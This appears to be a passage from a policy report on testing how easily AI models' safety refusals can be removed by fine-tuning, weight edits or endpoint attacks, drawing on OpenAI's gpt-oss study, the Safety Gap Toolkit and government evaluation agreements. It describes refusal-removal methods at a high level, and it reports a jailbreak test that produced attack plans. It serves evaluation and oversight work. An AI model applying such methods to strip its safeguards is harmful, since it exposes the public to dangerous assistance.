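Developers sometimes give outside testers a version of the model that answers without safety refusals. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company did this for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Specialists tried their own biological scenarios on these versions and judged how much the answers would help a novice. Tests of the ordinary models would mostly have measured refusals.

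A helpful-only model shows what the model can do without refusals, but not how hard the refusals are to remove. The developer made it using the weights, its own training data and its own staff, and the work may have taken an afternoon or a month. The developer may even have started from a copy without safety training, in which case it didn't remove any refusals. Two models could have equally capable helpful-only versions even if one loses its refusals after ten training steps and the other after ten thousand.

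The helpful-only version is still a useful reference point for an endpoint test. Suppose an evaluator removes a model's refusals through the endpoint, and the altered model answers 50% of a set of difficult questions correctly. If the helpful-only version answers 80% correctly, the attack has probably damaged the model, and a better attack might produce a more dangerous one.

A helpful-only version of the model can also help an agency decide how much testing to pay for. If specialists find that this version gives a novice little real help, it matters less how hard the refusals are to remove. The specialists should allow for an attacker who also trains the model in new skills, as OpenAI did in its study of gpt-oss.

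### OpenAI's own attack on gpt-oss

The gpt-oss study is the best public example of a developer attacking its own model's weights. OpenAI designed the study itself rather than following an outsider's specification, though outside reviewers changed parts of it.

Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who had good training infrastructure and specialist data but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They removed nearly all the refusals by using reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. They needed to adjust the hyperparameters only mildly to preserve its general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

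The biology version did about as well as OpenAI's o3 on average across four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It scored roughly three to five points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Most of its improvement came from no longer refusing and from using the browser.

In cybersecurity, neither removing refusals nor extra training made much difference. The released model had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The extra training raised its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and every model scored 0% in the simulated computer networks unless it received hints. An evaluator who tests a model only on subjects where it doesn't refuse will learn nothing about its safeguards.

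For someone interested in removability, the study's main gap is that readers can't work out the smallest budget that would have been enough. The researchers published only high-level details of the training, to avoid helping attackers.

The study may also have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues note that their specialist datasets were small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might restore the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. But the comparison with rival open-weight models probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk, because OpenAI did not fine-tune those models.

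### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the method. According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

METR (2025) reports that the review led OpenAI to add training data on errors in laboratory procedures and to rerun all the models on a corrected version of a test that had overestimated their performance. OpenAI also published results for a version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed, which helps separate refusal from lack of ability.

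METR made 17 of the recommendations. It writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of them, but the entries in METR's table add up to eight.

The reviewers had limited material and time. OpenAI initially gave them an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of a different model, o4-mini. They then had a one-hour session to ask questions. A recommendation counted as in scope only if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

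METR also couldn't check the standard that OpenAI applied to the results. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for "High" biological and chemical capability in advance, but didn't share the thresholds or its reasons for choosing them. The review can therefore support the claim that OpenAI's method was reasonable, but it is much weaker evidence that gpt-oss fell below a dangerous level.

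OpenAI says it asked for a review rather than an independent repeat because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. That is a good reason for the part of the study that assumed a seven-figure budget, but it hardly justifies not letting outsiders test the removal of refusals, which can be as cheap as Arditi and colleagues' direct edit. An agency that wants to know only how easily refusals can be removed can ask for a much smaller test than OpenAI's.

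### Making a developer-run test easier to trust

The evaluator should choose the attacks, the judge and the utility limit, and keep the final test prompts secret until training has finished. The developer should hand over the logs and answers from every run, including failed runs. One of the attacks should be a control that has already worked on several open-weight models. If it fails, the evaluator should look for a mistake in the setup before crediting the safety training.

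The evaluator can also ask the developer to repeat some runs while someone watches. Suppose the developer reports 40 runs and the evaluator picks five at random to repeat. If eight of the 40 reports are wrong, the chance of picking at least one of them is 69%. If only one is wrong, the chance is 12.5%, and that one could be the attack that worked. Random checks are better at finding widespread errors than isolated ones, so the evaluator should use some of the repeats on the attacks that seemed most likely to succeed.

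Developers can share more internal evidence than OpenAI did in the gpt-oss review. When METR reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of an internal review, and its staff answered questions in writing and in interviews. Interviews are especially useful for learning about attacks that a company tried but left out of its report.

### Supervised work on the weights

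An evaluator who works on the weights inside the developer's facilities relies less on what the developer reports, and can edit the weights directly as well as fine-tune the model. The weights stay on the developer's machines, and the evaluator takes away only the results.

This remains an unusual arrangement. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) found that outside assessments most often covered only a model's inputs and outputs.

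Time is likely to be the main limit, because runs on a frontier model would take much longer than runs on the small models used in most published tests. A visiting team should prepare its code on an open-weight model before it arrives, then start with a direct edit of the weights and a few well-tuned fine-tuning attacks.

The team should also check that it has the right model. It can send the same harmless prompts to the supplied copy and the public service, with randomness set as low as possible. Large differences would need an explanation, although close agreement wouldn't prove that the two sets of weights are identical.

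### Small open models as stand-ins

An evaluator with none of this access can practise on an open-weight model, which will usually be much smaller than the closed one. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from FAR.AI, helps show what evaluators can learn from such a test. The researchers removed safeguards from Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They used fine-tuning, including a version with 51 harmful examples, and the direct edit that removes the refusal direction.

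They then measured how often each model complied with dangerous requests and how accurately it answered harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects. Multiplying the two estimates the model's "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference in this estimate before and after the safeguards are removed.

Both small and large models lost their refusals. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The safety gap therefore widened as the models grew.

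The raw accuracies understate the difference in knowledge, because guessing among four answers gives 25%. After a standard correction for guessing, the smallest model scored about 40% and the largest about 80%. A test on the smallest model would have correctly shown that its family's refusals were removable, but would have suggested that an attacker could use only about half as much knowledge as the largest model contains.

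Testing on a small model can also exaggerate the damage an attack does. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the loss was smaller in larger models. The direct edit caused little loss at any size tested.

These results come from two families with ordinary safety training, so they may not hold for a closed model with stronger safeguards. Even within the Llama family, the 70-billion-weight model complied with dangerous requests much more often than the others before anyone altered it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested the largest model in a compressed form and did not apply the direct edit to it. Their estimate of dangerous capability is also indirect, and will be too high if a model answers dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones. Their paper, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*,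 cautions that the small datasets may not fully reveal what a model can do.

An open-weight model is most useful for checking the evaluator's attack. If a training file removes the refusals of several open models but fails through the vendor's endpoint, the file is probably not badly made. The closed model may be more resistant, or the endpoint may have limited the training. If the file also fails on the open models, the evaluator should improve it before paying for more jobs.

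### Access given to official evaluators

Public documents show that official evaluators have received models with weakened safeguards, but give much less detail about fine-tuning or access to weights. The clearest account comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. MeriTalk reports that CAISI's original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024 and that CAISI has since renegotiated them.

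According to a NIST announcement, developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. These could be helpful-only models or models without filters, and testing either kind doesn't show how hard the safety training is to remove. The announcement doesn't mention weights or fine-tuning.

NIST gives even less detail about defence bodies. Evaluators from across government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments, but NIST doesn't name any defence body or describe what access one would have. A classified test could involve anything from ordinary prompts to work on the weights.

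OpenAI's November 2025 account names the UK AI Security Institute as a partner, again without describing the institute's access. Four of the institute's staff helped write the paper by Casper and colleagues, which argues for testing open-weight models under tampering. That shows expertise in such tests but isn't evidence that the institute has run them on a closed model. A defence ministry that wants to rely on either institute's findings should ask whether the institute's evaluators altered the weights and, if so, how.

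Providers that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to give evaluation teams adequate access. Where appropriate, this access includes a helpful-only version of the model, its activations (internal values) and its gradients, which show how small changes to the weights would affect its output. The list doesn't include the weights themselves or a right to fine-tune.

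The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one that has already passed assessment or they search early and find nobody qualified.

These are promises, and the code doesn't record what access any evaluator has received. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Companies can also comply with the law behind the code in other ways. The Commission's powers to enforce that law, including by requesting access to models, began on 2 August 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

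OpenAI's GPT-5 is one example of outside testing in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists API access to a helpful-only or base model as the deepest access any named outside tester had. The longest continuous access before release was between two and three weeks.

*Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress. Its investigators used prompts to get past the safeguards on four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. Such tests show what a user can get from a finished service, but because they leave the weights unchanged, they can't show whether refusals would survive further training. A vendor could respond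 to the results by adding a filter, which would leave the model just as easy to retrain.

### Objections to deeper access

The most serious objection to letting outsiders work on the weights is the risk of theft. Someone who copied them would have the model permanently, and every extra person with access adds some risk. To reduce this risk, the EU code asks signatories to check the backgrounds of people who might obtain access to unreleased weights, limit the number of such people, and use secure hardware where appropriate. The objection is much weaker against the other options, because the weights never leave the developer's control. A developer that considers even supervised work too risky could still run the evaluator's attacks itself.

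Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Contract excerpts published by OpenAI treat the outputs of its unreleased models as confidential, along with work that evaluators produce using them. Evaluators must get OpenAI's approval before publishing their findings. The agreements make it possible to share sensitive material, but they also give the company whose models are being tested some control over what the public can read.

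METR accepted such terms for the gpt-oss review. OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and published papers. METR did so and stated that its conclusions had not changed. A government evaluator should agree before the test that it can give the full results to the officials making the decision, even if the public report leaves some of them out.

The third worry is that someone will misuse a copy of the model after its safeguards are removed. Every successful attack creates such a copy, and a frontier model without refusals could be more dangerous than any altered model already available. The developer can reduce the risk by keeping the copy on its own servers, limiting access to named people and deleting it after the test. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already make helpful-only models for their own use, so for them the added risk comes mainly from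 letting more people use one.

Monitoring those people can conflict with the evaluator's independence. A developer that reads every prompt could spot misuse, but it could also learn the test questions and train its next model on them. The EU code bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's permission. As a compromise, the developer could record who used the model and how much, while the evaluator keeps the prompts and answers for a later audit.

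These objections may give a vendor good reason to refuse deeper access, but they don't justify describing an endpoint test as if it had covered the weights. The agency still lacks evidence from the weights and has to decide whether it can accept that uncertainty.

### Wording the finding

A finding should state its limits next to the result, because officials often copy a single sentence into a briefing. The examples below use invented figures, including the coastguard's threshold of 0.30 and its limits of 500 steps per job and 10% capability loss.

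If an attack succeeded through the endpoint:

> The evaluator ran 30 fine-tuning jobs through the vendor's endpoint in November 2026, with the usual checks on. The best attack raised the model's harmfulness score from 0.04 to 0.60 and reduced its capability by 4%. A customer could therefore remove the safeguards during that period. Someone with direct access to the same weights could remove them at least as thoroughly within 500 training steps, and possibly more so.

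If the vendor let every job run and the attacks failed:

> The vendor accepted all 30 training files and released all 30 models for testing, and none of the models scored above 0.12. The evaluator found no way for a customer to remove the safeguards within this budget. The vendor chose the training method and limited the settings, so the result does not show how hard it would be for someone with the weights to remove the safeguards.

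If the vendor blocked the attacks:

> The vendor's checks stopped all 30 attempts during the test, rejecting 24 training files and blocking the six models trained on the others. The evaluator could not score any altered model, so how easily the safety training can be removed remains unknown.

When some jobs failed and the vendor blocked others, as in the original coastguard test, the report should give a separate count for each rather than say that "the safeguards resisted 30 attacks".
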